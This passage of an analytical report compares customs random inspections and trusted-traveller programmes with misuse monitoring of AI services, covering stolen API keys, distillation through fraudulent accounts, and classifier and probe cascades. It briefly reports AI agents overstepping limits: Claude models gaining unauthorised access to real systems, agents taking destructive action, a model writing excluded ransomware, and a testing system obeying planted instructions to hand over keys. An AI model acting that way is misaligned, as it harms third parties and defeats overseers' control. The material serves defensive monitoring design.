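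The comparison makes the programme look too good. Express delivery companies, which carry huge numbers of small parcels, accounted for 81 percent of all incidents, so a share of incidents and a share of import value measure very different things. CBP's figures for members also left out incidents that its field offices found or that members reported themselves. And if CBP does examine members less often, it will have missed some of their violations.

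CBP's response to incidents is easier to judge. Its guidance required a full analysis of every incident involving a member, to decide who was at fault and whether to suspend the member. Staff completed 35 analyses, fewer than 2 percent of the number required. CBP officials said that the guidance was out of date and that they ordered an analysis only when they thought one was needed.

In September 2021, inspectors seized prescription medication from one airline's cargo, and CBP recorded, without giving a reason, that it would not analyse the incident. The airline was involved in 37 more incidents before CBP suspended it in October 2023. CBP reinstated it in April 2024, and by the end of that September it had been involved in another 76, the first on the day it was reinstated. An airline may not be to blame for what its many customers send, but CBP had no written criteria for deciding that,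 so it could not show why it had let the airline stay in the programme.

The value of membership can keep a company honest only if CBP is likely to take it away. Of the 480 members with incidents, CBP suspended or removed 166.

### Random samples as a way of measuring

When customs officers search only the cars that look suspicious, they can't tell how much smuggling they miss. If they search 50,000 such cars and find drugs in 400, those 400 could be nearly all the smugglers that day or a small fraction of them, because the officers don't know what was in the cars they waved through.

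Since the 1990s, US customs has addressed this with a programme called COMPEX. It picks a random sample of travellers whom officers have just cleared and searches them thoroughly. Any violation it finds is one that the ordinary process missed. GAO's *Land Ports of Entry* explains how CBP turns the result into an interception rate, the share of all major violations that officers catch:

interception rate = *F* / (*F* + *m* × *N*),

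where *F* is the number of violations officers found in the normal way, *m* is the share of the random sample with a violation, and *N* is the number of travellers whom officers cleared without a closer search.

Suppose a million cars cross a border. Officers search the 50,000 most suspicious, find 400 violations, and clear the other 950,000. They then search a random sample of 10,000 cleared cars and find 20 more violations, a rate of 0.2 percent. That implies about 1,900 violations among all the cleared cars, so the targeted searches caught 400 of about 2,300, or 17 percent.

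In the same figures, officers found a violation in 0.8 percent of the cars they chose to inspect, four times the rate in the random sample. Targeting can therefore work much better than chance and still miss most violations.

The real results for the 2000 budget year had the same pattern. They appear in GAO's *Customs and INS* (2001).

| Customs' own estimates for 2000 | Land crossings | Airports |
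|---|---|---|
| Share of serious violations that officers caught | 15.3% | 20.4% |
| Effectiveness of targeted searches compared with random ones | 12.6 times | 15.6 times |

The first row suggests that about five in six serious violations at land crossings went undetected, though a manager who looked only at the second row would be pleased with the targeting. Customs could not have estimated that share by searching more of the people it already suspected.

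The method is limited because it counts a missed violation only if the thorough search finds it. If the searches in the example found only half of the violations present, the true number missed would be 3,800 and the interception rate would be less than 10 percent. COMPEX, for instance, was poorly suited to finding people who travel on someone else's documents, because officers did not routinely take fingerprints during the search.

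Small samples also give imprecise estimates. With 20 violations in a sample of 10,000, the interception rate in the example could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 26 percent. COMPEX dealt with this by using a very large sample, with more than 640,000 random inspections in the 2012 budget year, 456,000 of them on vehicles at land crossings. Even so, the Department of Homeland Security later judged the sample too small to estimate how many people enter unlawfully through official crossings.

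The problem is worse in a trusted tier, where violations should be rarest. If three in every 1,000 SENTRI cars carried drugs, CBP could thoroughly search 1,000 of them at random and still have a 5 percent chance of finding nothing. At that rate, the crossings of 2013 would have included nearly 38,000 drug loads. A clean sample of this size can rule out widespread abuse of a trusted lane, but not smuggling at a low rate.

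CBP has not extended random sampling to commercial trucks. Officials told GAO that violations are less frequent in trucks than in private cars, so the sample would have to be large, and that trucks take longer to search. They thought the sampling would delay trade. CBP therefore has no comparable measure of what it misses in truck cargo, where C-TPAT members are supposed to receive fewer examinations.

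### When staff bend the random draw

A random sample gives a reliable estimate only if the selection is random and the searches are thorough. When GAO's auditors visited Los Angeles International Airport in 2001, an inspector watching two lines told them that he always made his random selection from the same one. At San Ysidro, they saw inspectors glance over a selected car, apparently without questioning the people in it or running the required computer checks. The programme also left out pedestrians and bus passengers at San Ysidro, who made up about a third of travellers there.

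None of this was necessarily dishonest. Random searches are tedious because they nearly always find nothing, and a busy inspector has more promising targets. By 2012 a computer chose the cars for random inspection at land crossings, but managers and senior officers still picked the airport passengers by hand. Ports reportedly suspended random inspections at times to shorten queues.

In March 2020 CBP suspended COMPEX at land crossings because the pandemic had reduced travel. Traffic came back, but in February 2024 the programme was still suspended while CBP reviewed its methods, and the government had no estimate of missed major violations for 2021 or 2022. The programme was easy to cut because stopping it had no visible effect on smuggling. The Congressional Research Service had pointed out years earlier that CBP kept the results secret and that Congress had never held a public hearing on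 the programme, so few outsiders knew enough about it to miss it.

Officials can also take money to interfere with a random draw. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2023) examines Madagascar's main port, where the rules required customs to assign each import declaration to an inspector at random so that importers couldn't choose a friendly one. The paper compares the actual assignments with what chance would produce.

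If ten inspectors share the work equally and a customs broker files 100 declarations, each inspector should get about ten of them. If one inspector gets 40, somebody has almost certainly interfered, even if nobody can identify a particular declaration that was misdirected.

Chalendard and colleagues found that declarations assigned to inspectors in suspicious ways carried a higher risk of tax evasion, yet inspectors cleared them faster and were less likely to report fraud. The lost revenue was about 3 percent of all taxes collected, and most of it involved a small number of inspectors and brokers. Having an outside party take over the assignments disrupted the old pattern, which supported the researchers' method. But the people involved soon found a new way to manipulate the process, and the corruption resumed.

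Madagascar assigned inspectors to shipments at random, whereas COMPEX chooses at random whom to inspect. Both depend on someone carrying out the draw honestly. Random selection has an advantage over judgement because an auditor can test it. An official who uses discretion can always give a reason for having chosen one importer over another. If a random draw keeps favouring the same people, the only innocent explanation is a fault in the system.

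### Random checks that improve targeting

Many customs agencies now use software to choose shipments for inspection. The software is trained on the results of past inspections, so it learns only about the kinds of shipment that inspectors have opened. If it gives a type of importer a low risk score, nobody inspects those importers, no fraud comes to light, and the score seems justified. Fraudsters who move into that category can go undetected for a long time.

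Kim, Mai and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, tested a remedy on several years of customs records from three African countries. They simulated an agency that repeatedly picks a batch of imports to inspect and retrains its software on the results. One version always picked the shipments that looked most fraudulent. Another used part of its inspections on shipments for which the software's predictions were uncertain.

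The version that inspected only likely frauds collected more revenue at first. As trade patterns changed, however, its predictions became outdated, and the mixed version eventually did better. Some inspections that look wasteful today therefore pay for themselves later by finding fraud the software would otherwise have missed.

This is better evidence for exploration than for purely random selection. The mixed version looked for shipments from which the software could learn most, so it would seldom choose one that the software confidently rated as safe. That matters for a trusted tier, because its members are the people the system is confident about. If attackers have joined the tier or are using its members, the software may be wrong even when its confidence is high, and random checks would reach cases that a search for uncertainty would miss. The simulation also used old records, so its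 fraudsters could not react to the new selection method.

### When inspectors choose better than chance

The most direct test of extra random inspections comes from pollution control, and the result was unfavourable. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, which inspects factories for breaches of emissions limits. The regulator had too few inspectors to visit every plant regularly and normally chose for itself which ones to inspect.

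The researchers randomly divided plants into two groups. The regulator treated one group as before. In the other, it doubled the inspection rate, with the extra visits going to randomly chosen plants. If more frequent and less predictable checks deter violations, the second group should have become noticeably cleaner.

Compliance with the standards rose only slightly. The extra inspections found plenty of plants over the limit, but fewer extreme violators than the inspections the regulator chose itself, and the regulator severely punished mainly the extreme violators. A typical plant in the group with extra inspections was therefore inspected more often without facing a much higher risk of a costly penalty.

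Duflo and colleagues then used the results to model how the regulator chose which plants to inspect. Half of the plants could expect less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator suspected of being the dirtiest might get ten. According to the model, inspecting a plant the regulator chose reduced pollution about three times as much as inspecting one chosen at random.

This is strong evidence because the researchers assigned the extra inspections by experiment in a working agency. It contradicts the common suspicion that officials use discretion lazily or corruptly, and it agrees with the American customs figures, in which targeted searches were more than 12 times as effective as random ones. An agency with experienced inspectors and a limited budget will usually catch more by trusting their judgement than by choosing at random. Replacing their choices with random ones for the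 sake of fairness or unpredictability can do real harm.

How widely the result applies depends on two features of the setting. First, factories are easy to recognise and slow to change. The regulator could remember which plants had been dirty, and a dirty plant could not pass as clean by applying for a different status or using a neighbour's good reputation. The El Paso smugglers did the equivalent every night. Where wrongdoers can move into the group that inspectors ignore, inspectors can rely less on past experience to find them.

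The second is the penalty. The extra visits in Gujarat mostly uncovered moderate violations that the regulator seldom penalized heavily, so even unpredictable inspections gave those plants little reason to clean up. Random checks might have achieved more if every violation found had carried a serious penalty, though the experiment did not test that.

The regulator also visited the plants it thought were clean, though rarely, and it decided how often. The experiment compared adding many random inspections to the usual ones with adding none, so it does not show how useful a small number would be for checking the regulator's own judgement.

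Making a small share of searches random would only slightly reduce the number of violations an agency finds. If targeted searches are 12.6 times as effective as random ones, as customs estimated for land crossings, an agency that switched 5 percent of its searches from targeted to random would find about 4.6 percent fewer violations. With the three-to-one ratio from Gujarat, it would lose about 3.3 percent of the benefit. The actual loss would probably be smaller, since the agency would give up its least promising targets first. In exchange, it could estimate what its inspectors were missing, which in American customs was most of the serious violations.

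## Do the lessons from airports and customs hold for AI services?

The El Paso smugglers had to follow each commuter and open each car at night, but people who steal access to AI services can work on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them automatically for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. Anthropic chose the report's cases as the most notable of the operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so they show how attackers get accounts but not how common each method is.

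### Four ways to reach an account

Jackson and colleagues at RAND considered three ways to exploit a trusted-traveller programme. An attacker could join it, use an honest member, or recruit one. They largely set aside impersonation because they expected members' credentials to include biometric identification. An API key has no biometric link to a person, and impersonation appears repeatedly in Anthropic's cases.

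| Route | Airport or border example | AI service example |
|---|---|---|
| Join under false pretences | An attacker applies for trusted status | Fraudulent accounts, including some in security research programmes |
| Use an honest member | Drugs under a SENTRI commuter's car | Hidden instructions that an AI company's own system obeys |
| Recruit a member | A trusted traveller joins a terrorist group | A contractor's access helps outsiders reach a restricted model |
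| Impersonate a member | Difficult if officers check biometrics | Stolen API keys and logins |

A thief can sell a stolen API key or use it to run attacks at the owner's expense, and the provider will attribute the activity to the owner. In spring 2026 a politically motivated hacker attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys, and mixed the attacks with the owners' normal traffic. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In both cases the thieves took the keys from Anthropic's customers and did not break into Anthropic itself.

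Many stolen keys end up with resellers, who offer cheap access to AI models and replace each key when it stops working. One group advertised discounted access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers. Resale undermines vetting because the person using an account may not be the one the provider checked.

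Other attackers open accounts of their own. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude so they could train their own models on its answers. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

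Most of this required only ordinary accounts, but people also posed as defenders. Anthropic found that fraudsters most often exploited security research programmes, educational accounts and start-up schemes, and it tightened verification for all three.

An attacker may also have genuine credentials. One criminal in Anthropic's September report claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted. Another operation, which attacked about 50 organisations, included a computing student who had interned at a security company and was interviewing at another. Anthropic accepts credit for finding flaws as a credential from some applicants. Such credit is good evidence of skill but weaker evidence of honesty.

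Front organisations are a more expensive way to look respectable. In October 2026, OpenAI exposed a Russian influence campaign behind the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The centre recruited local people who apparently didn't know who they were working for and did real research in good faith, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). In another case, OpenAI banned accounts in Russia that promoted a supposed expert institute in Israel, whose website contained copied and misattributed academic work.

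The operators built these fronts to influence the public, and OpenAI doesn't describe either one as an attempt to enter a trust tier. But a vetting team that checked the Social Research Center for original publications and sincere employees would have found them. A state that can pay for such a front can probably also wait until its business registration is a year old.

Attackers can exploit an honest customer without first stealing its login. A Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in an AI company's automated testing system, which then handed over the company's keys to several providers' models. The criminal tried similar techniques on about 30 AI companies in four days. The criminal wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but tried more than a dozen ways to reach it without success.

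### Outsiders in a restricted model

Another group did reach a restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic limited to about 40 companies in April 2026 because of its ability to find software flaws. A few people in a private chat group got in on the day of the announcement, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account that they guessed the model's location and were still using it when the story came out. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic was investigating and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

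The group reportedly hadn't used Mythos for cyberattacks, so a filter for dangerous requests would have had little to flag. A random check that also verified that the user was on the approved list might have exposed them. Checks of trusted accounts should therefore cover who is using the model as well as what they ask.

David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. Suppose 2,000 people have access and each has a one in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in. The chance that at least one of them will is 86 percent. With 25 people, the limit in the most privileged tier of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, the chance is 2.5 percent. Limiting the number of users lowers this risk even when the provider can't tell which of them will cause trouble.

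In its September report, Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos-class models apart from one distillation case. This is encouraging, but Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were available for less than three of the nine months the report covers.

### Where AI services differ from checkpoints

Attackers reach trusted accounts in much the same ways as they reach trusted lanes, but the conditions around them are different.

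| | Traveller | AI user |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | One body | As many accounts as the user can open, buy or steal |
| Practice | Takes a trip, and carrying a weapon risks arrest | Takes a few requests, and failure often costs nothing |
| Penalty | Possibly prison | Usually a closed account |
| Record | Little to re-examine once the traveller has gone | The full text, if someone stores it |
| Coverage | Officers can search only some people thoroughly | Software can inspect every request |
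| Duration | One crossing may be enough | A serious campaign usually takes many sessions |

Attackers' ability to practice is a bigger problem for AI providers than it was for airports. Terrorists couldn't test an airport's basic check without risking arrest, but AI users can test the equivalent check with real attempts at misuse. According to Anthropic, one AI company sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting its hidden reasoning. Most of the techniques failed, and the company used the ones that worked in a larger attack.

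The advice to strengthen the check that everyone goes through still holds, since real-time filters cover users who were wrongly approved during vetting. But a filter may not remain effective after attackers have had thousands of attempts against it. Random reviews of stored conversations are much harder to test, because the user gets no immediate response. A ban eventually shows the user that something went wrong. Delaying the ban can make the cause harder to identify, but the misuse may continue in the meantime.

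Having many accounts weakens the effect of any single check. If Anthropic had randomly reviewed 2 percent of the 24,000 fraudulent accounts and recognised half of them as fraudulent, it would have found about 240. Random checks would almost certainly have revealed that something was wrong, but closing only those 240 would have removed 1 percent of the companies' accounts.

To seriously damage such a network, the provider has to use each account it discovers to find the related ones. Anthropic linked one company's accounts by their shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing. Another company used several kinds of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise. The airport debate was partly about this ability to link the members of a group. AI providers have more data for it than an airport does, but their opponents can also create more accounts that seem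 unrelated.

Bans alone often fail to stop people. Anthropic closed nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to the Chinese company Alibaba, which quickly moved its traffic to other accounts. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that came back after OpenAI exposed it in October 2024. In inspection games, heavier penalties make low check rates sufficient. This result is less useful for ordinary AI accounts than at a border, because banned users can often return. It applies better to a vetted company that would lose clients, or to an employee who could face prosecution.

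Users' ability to replace their accounts also limits what a provider can learn from experience. The pollution inspectors in Gujarat did better than chance partly because they remembered which factories had been dirty. A provider can remember a banned account, but that helps only if it recognises the next account the same person opens.

### Using the record

AI providers can go back over stored conversations, whereas a customs officer who learns of a new hiding place can't search last month's cars again. Anthropic recently searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have had harmful uses.

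Two cases in Anthropic's September report show why a provider may need more than filters. Researchers doing state-supported work used Claude to design or modify toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes. Anthropic's biological filter let most of this through by design, because it is meant to keep novices from making known weapons. Anthropic closed the accounts in May 2026 for breaking its rules on supported regions. It concluded that offering such capabilities safely requires knowing who the users are and keeping records of their use.

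A monitoring exemption removes the provider's record of a user's text. Anthropic lists "ZDR abuse" (ZDR stands for zero data retention) among the ways that researchers associated with hostile states evade its controls. This is direct evidence that attackers exploit exemptions as well as ordinary accounts. Anthropic will probably undercount these cases, since a provider has less evidence about users whose text it doesn't keep.

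Software can also check every trusted user at little extra cost per person, which no airport could do with thorough searches. In RAND's model, the screening of trusted travellers could fall to a quarter of the normal effort. An AI provider can keep its automated checks of trusted users at the normal level because these checks create no queue, though it might still reduce human review to protect privacy.

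A long campaign gives that software many chances to catch an attacker. Suppose the software reviews every account each day and has a 10 percent chance of recognising a particular attacker. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for three weeks, and over that period the software would have an 89 percent chance of recognising the attacker at least once. If human reviewers instead examined a random 1 percent of accounts each day, and recognised the attacker half the times they examined the attacker's account, their chance would be only about 10 percent.

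The 89 percent figure assumes that each day's review has an independent chance of catching an attacker. An attacker who knows how to fool the software may fool it every day, in which case three weeks of reviews achieve no more than a single review. Random human reviews of accounts that the software has cleared are the way to discover this, much as COMPEX measured what customs officers missed. Unlike searching a truck, reading a stored conversation delays nobody, so the case for random checks is stronger for AI services than at the border.

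A reviewer who reads only single exchanges can still miss misuse. A China-based company used Claude to power more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps that claimed to be fully human. The personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed how the company made money or deceived its users. As with the click farm, a reviewer would probably have had to examine the whole operation to find the fraud.

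Campaigns may last for weeks, but the worst damage can happen on the first day. In one case, the ShinyHunters affiliates went from a single stolen developer key to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A monthly random check could catch them later and limit the number of victims, but it would be too slow to protect the first one. To protect that victim, the provider needs real-time filters and automated monitoring that can react within hours.

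### Trusted customers with untrustworthy agents

A provider that vets a customer learns about the customer, but almost nothing about how the customer's AI agents will behave when they carry out long tasks with little supervision. A trusted traveller's luggage doesn't act on its own, so airports don't have this problem.

When Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September, it cited agents that took destructive action on their own as part of the evidence for closer monitoring. In July it had reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which it published in September 2026, covers four such incidents, all during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet.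 A security trust tier is meant to admit the kind of people who run such tests.

An agent can also act for an attacker without its owner knowing, as the AI company's testing system did when it handed over its keys. The owner is then like a commuter who unknowingly carries drugs hidden under the car, except that the agent, unlike the car, actively helps the attacker.

Entry costs and penalties influence people who weigh gains and losses, but they are unlikely to restrain an AI agent that misunderstands its task or follows planted instructions. A provider can't rely on deterrence in these cases, so its checks have to catch the behaviour itself, and a customer's good record is a poor reason to reduce them. The checks matter more when vetted customers get fewer refusals, because the filters then block less of what their agents try to do.

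Customers have more reason to accept this kind of monitoring. Companies that helped Anthropic design its new safeguards already watched their employees for insider threats and wanted help watching their agents. A customer wants to know when its agent has broken into something, unless the customer is dishonest and would prefer that nobody found out.

### Attackers who switch to downloadable models

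An attacker who finds a hosted service too risky can download a model and run it on their own computers, where no provider can read the requests or close the account. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to help with phishing and malware, and asked it about automating more of the work with DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download.

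The gap between downloadable and hosted models determines how much a provider can achieve by monitoring. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) calculated that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI (October 2026) found a longer gap for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Raschka's comparison includes only models the public can use, so restricted models such as Mythos may be further ahead.

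This alternative changes what a check rate achieves. In the earlier inspection game, an attacker gained an average of 10 − 50*p* from misuse at a check rate of *p*, so a rate of 20 percent was enough to deter misuse. If the attacker could instead gain 7 from a downloadable model at no risk, they would switch to that model once *p* rose above 6 percent.

The provider would then see misuse disappear from its service at less than a third of the original check rate, but the attacker would still gain 7 elsewhere. Martonosi and Barnett's airport model also left out this displacement, but the problem is greater for AI because downloading another model is usually easier than planning a different kind of terrorist attack.

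Monitoring can still delay attackers. If they have to wait six months for a certain hacking ability, defenders can use the restricted version to find and fix flaws first. Attackers also have to pay to run downloadable models at scale, whereas with a stolen key someone else pays. The criminal who attacked 30 AI companies in pursuit of an unreleased model evidently thought its lead over downloadable models was worth a lot of effort. Keeping attackers out of a trust tier is therefore most valuable for the newest models, and becomes less valuable as downloadable ones catch up.

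### Identity checks and hardware keys

Because attackers can easily replace or steal accounts, providers have tried to tie trusted accounts more closely to people. OpenAI required existing individual members of Daybreak to protect their accounts with a physical security key by October 1, 2026. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* distinguishes this requirement from the identity check that members go through when they apply. The check uses a government ID and other signals to connect a real person to the account. The key then protects the account at each login, because the secret needed to sign in is stored on a device that is hard to copy.

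The rules also limit ways to avoid using a key. OpenAI doesn't count a passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager as a key, and its support staff can't bypass the protection for someone who claims to have lost one. Anyone who uses a recovery code has to wait 48 hours to complete the recovery. Members who switch off the protection can lose their trusted status, and must then verify their identity again to reapply.

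These measures matter most against thieves, whom a ban hardly affects. In the earlier entry-cost example, a thief who spends 5 to steal a login and could gain 10 is deterred only if the provider checks every trusted account. If a hardware key raises the cost of theft to 8, a check rate of 40 percent is enough:

(10 − 8) / (0.5 × 10) = 0.40.

That rate is still high, but it falls quickly as the cost of theft rises further, reaching 20 percent at a cost of 9.

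However, many of the thefts that Anthropic describes did not involve logging in. The thieves took API keys, which software uses without a person present, or session tokens, which keep a user signed in after login. Requiring a hardware key at login does not by itself protect either. OpenAI's rule also applies only to individual members, while organisations go through a separate process. PreCheck's experience with several ways into one tier suggests that attackers will look for the one with the weakest protection.

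For API keys, a short lifespan is more useful. If the ShinyHunters victim had replaced its keys every seven days, as Anthropic requires in its Defense Access tier, the thieves could have used the stolen key for at most a week instead of three. Replacing keys fails if malware is still on the victim's computer. Some of the malware in Anthropic's report kept collecting new sessions after the victim had reset the old ones.

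Identity checks work mainly against people who join under false pretences. They make it harder to join, because an impostor needs a convincing identity as well as an email address. They also make a ban harder to escape, if the provider keeps a record of who was banned.

The criminal group that pursued the unreleased Claude model had also created verified accounts on exchanges and online marketplaces by defeating automated identity checks. It also tricked other people into completing genuine checks, then took over the verified sessions. Both techniques show that a successful identity check doesn't prove who will use the account afterwards, though neither is evidence that anyone has deceived OpenAI or Anthropic this way. OpenAI has also had to correct a technical fault in its own process, withdrawing Daybreak Blue approval from the affected individuals and inviting them to apply again.

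The penalty also depends on where the person lives. Anthropic traced some of the distillation accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek, and identified two people in a separate hacking operation as students at a Chinese university. It did this without a formal identity check, but an American company can do little to people in another country beyond closing their accounts and informing the authorities. A security tester in the United States who misuses a verified account risks losing their career and possibly going to prison. Identity checks therefore come closest to recreating the conditions at a border when users are under the jurisdiction of a court that will act on the evidence.

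## What do exemptions and random checks cost?

Nearly all AI users are honest, so most of what a provider spends on monitoring goes to checking people who have done nothing wrong. The costs include reviewers' time, computing, vetting and the storage of private data. The provider bears some of these costs and its users bear others.

### The arithmetic of rare misuse

Suppose a provider's software checks a million sessions, of which ten are misuse. The software flags 90 percent of the misuse and 0.1 percent of the honest sessions, producing nine correct flags and about 1,000 false alarms. At ten minutes per flag, the provider pays for about 168 hours of human review to confirm nine cases.

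Now suppose the million sessions come from vetted users, who misuse the service a tenth as often. Only one session is misuse, but honest sessions still set off about 1,000 false alarms, so reviewers spend almost as long and find about one case.

| Users | False alarm rate | Misuse found | Review time | Review time per case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 9 | 168 hours | 19 hours |
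| Ordinary | 0.01% | 9 | 18 hours | 2 hours |
| Vetted | 0.1% | 0.9 | 167 hours | 185 hours |
| Vetted | 0.01% | 0.9 | 17 hours | 19 hours |

The strongest efficiency argument for exempting trusted users from monitoring is that a provider short of reviewers would find about ten times as many cases of misuse by having them review ordinary users' flags instead of trusted users'.

But this argument is based on the number of cases, not on how much harm each one does. If misuse by a vetted user is ten times as harmful as misuse by anyone else, an hour of review prevents the same amount of harm in either group. That is plausible for users whose requests the model refuses less often. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI rated its Astra model a "critical" cybersecurity risk in September 2026 and planned to open the model's most advanced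 cybersecurity functions only to selected users at first.

A vetted user may also get more than the provider meant to allow. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes joining an early version of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. The approval excluded ransomware, but Claude Opus 4.7 wrote some anyway.

The review time an exemption saves also depends on how much traffic the tier produces. Suppose 100 organisations each fill all 25 places in Anthropic's Specialized tier, and every user runs 100 sessions a month. At a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, their 250,000 sessions produce about 250 false alarms, which take 42 hours to review. Exempting these users would save roughly a quarter of one reviewer's working time, which is small given that they are among the people who could do the most damage.

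### False alarms in practice

A rate of 0.1 percent is realistic for some kinds of work and far too low for others. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested a probe that reads the internal calculations of a model made by their company, Reflection AI. They ran it at two alarm thresholds on 3,217 harmless coding sessions and, separately, on single requests about cybersecurity.

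| | Stricter threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless coding sessions flagged | 0.09% | 0.56% |
| Harmless cybersecurity requests flagged | 2.00% | 5.73% |
| Harmful cybersecurity requests flagged | 67.6% | 78.7% |

At the stricter threshold, a million coding sessions would produce about 900 false alarms and 150 hours of review. A million of the harmless security requests would produce 20,000 false alarms and more than 3,300 hours of review. The comparison is rough, because a session contains many requests and the security requests came from a test of mistaken refusals. Still, it suggests that monitoring honest security testers takes much more review time than monitoring other users.

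The provider could exempt the testers, but it could also use what it learned in vetting them to review their flagged sessions faster. If a reviewer can see that a flagged session fits a project the tester declared, the review might take two minutes instead of ten. That would save four-fifths of the time, and reviewers would still examine every flag.

Who bears the burden of a false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. Sending a flagged request to a reviewer takes the provider's time and some of the user's privacy. Blocking the request automatically places little burden on the provider, so the provider can tolerate many more false alarms of this kind. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its safeguards passed requests to a weaker model in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. At 5 percent, a million sessions would include 50,000 of these, and having people review them would take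 more than 8,000 hours.

The burden fell heavily on biologists. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked and diverted to a weaker model, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. Two months later, it rewrote the rules its classifier learns from and cut these diversions by about 85 percent, though requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

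False alarms can be more disruptive when an AI agent is partway through a long task. Axios reported that OpenAI warned Astra's safeguards might mistakenly slow, pause or stop work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. People using ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review the flagged action, but a task running through the API stops.

### The falling cost of automated screening

Automated screening used to take enough computing to justify rationing it. Anthropic's first classifiers of this kind, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model and increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations.

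Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the cost with a cascade, in which a cheap check decides what a more expensive one has to examine. Their system, which looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, works as follows:

1. A linear probe scores every exchange while Claude is answering.
2. If the score is low, nothing more happens.
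3. If it passes a threshold, a separate classifier reads the prompt and response together.
4. The system combines the two scores and refuses if the result is high enough.

Frequent false alarms from the probe are acceptable because they lead to another check, not a refusal. During a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5 percent of exchanges (55,000 per million) to the larger classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05 percent (500 per million).

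The next table compares four designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested. The last column counts attacks that got detailed answers to most of a set of dangerous questions.

| Design | Computing cost, older design = 100 | Real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per million attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate checks of prompts and responses | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
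| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The cheapest design was also the hardest to defeat. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds about 1 percent to computing costs and cuts refusals of harmless queries by 87 percent from the original 0.38 percent. Refusals fell by about a third compared with the older design in the table.

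Google DeepMind found similar savings when monitoring for cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) warn that checking everything with a model as capable as the one being monitored could double the cost of a service. Their cascade relies on the probe alone when its score is very high or very low, and uses a language model for the remaining cases, about 8 percent. It made slightly fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

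The Reflection AI probe reduced output by 4.8 percent when it ran on the model's four GPUs (processors) while the model served 64 simultaneous users. Running the probe on a separate fifth GPU reduced output by only 0.6 percent. But the separate GPU was the more expensive option in this test, because the provider pays for five GPUs instead of four and average output per GPU falls by about a fifth.

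Monitoring takes engineering work as well as computing. An AI service processes fragments of many users' requests together, and the mixture changes at every step, so engineers have to track which calculations belong to which user. *Undercurrent* (2026) presents software that does this, which teams otherwise have to build by modifying the service's code themselves. Teams must also decide whether to let requests through unchecked if a probe fails.

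Screening that uses little compute still misses some attacks. Kramár and colleagues found that their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Their probes also performed poorly on long conversations unless redesigned.

### What is still worth sampling

When screening added nearly 24 percent to computing costs, a provider could have saved about 12 percent by exempting half its traffic. When screening adds only 1 percent, the same exemption saves half a percent. Providers now have little financial reason to exempt trusted users from automated screening, or to screen only a random sample of anyone's requests. Human review and detailed analysis of whole accounts are still expensive enough to ration.

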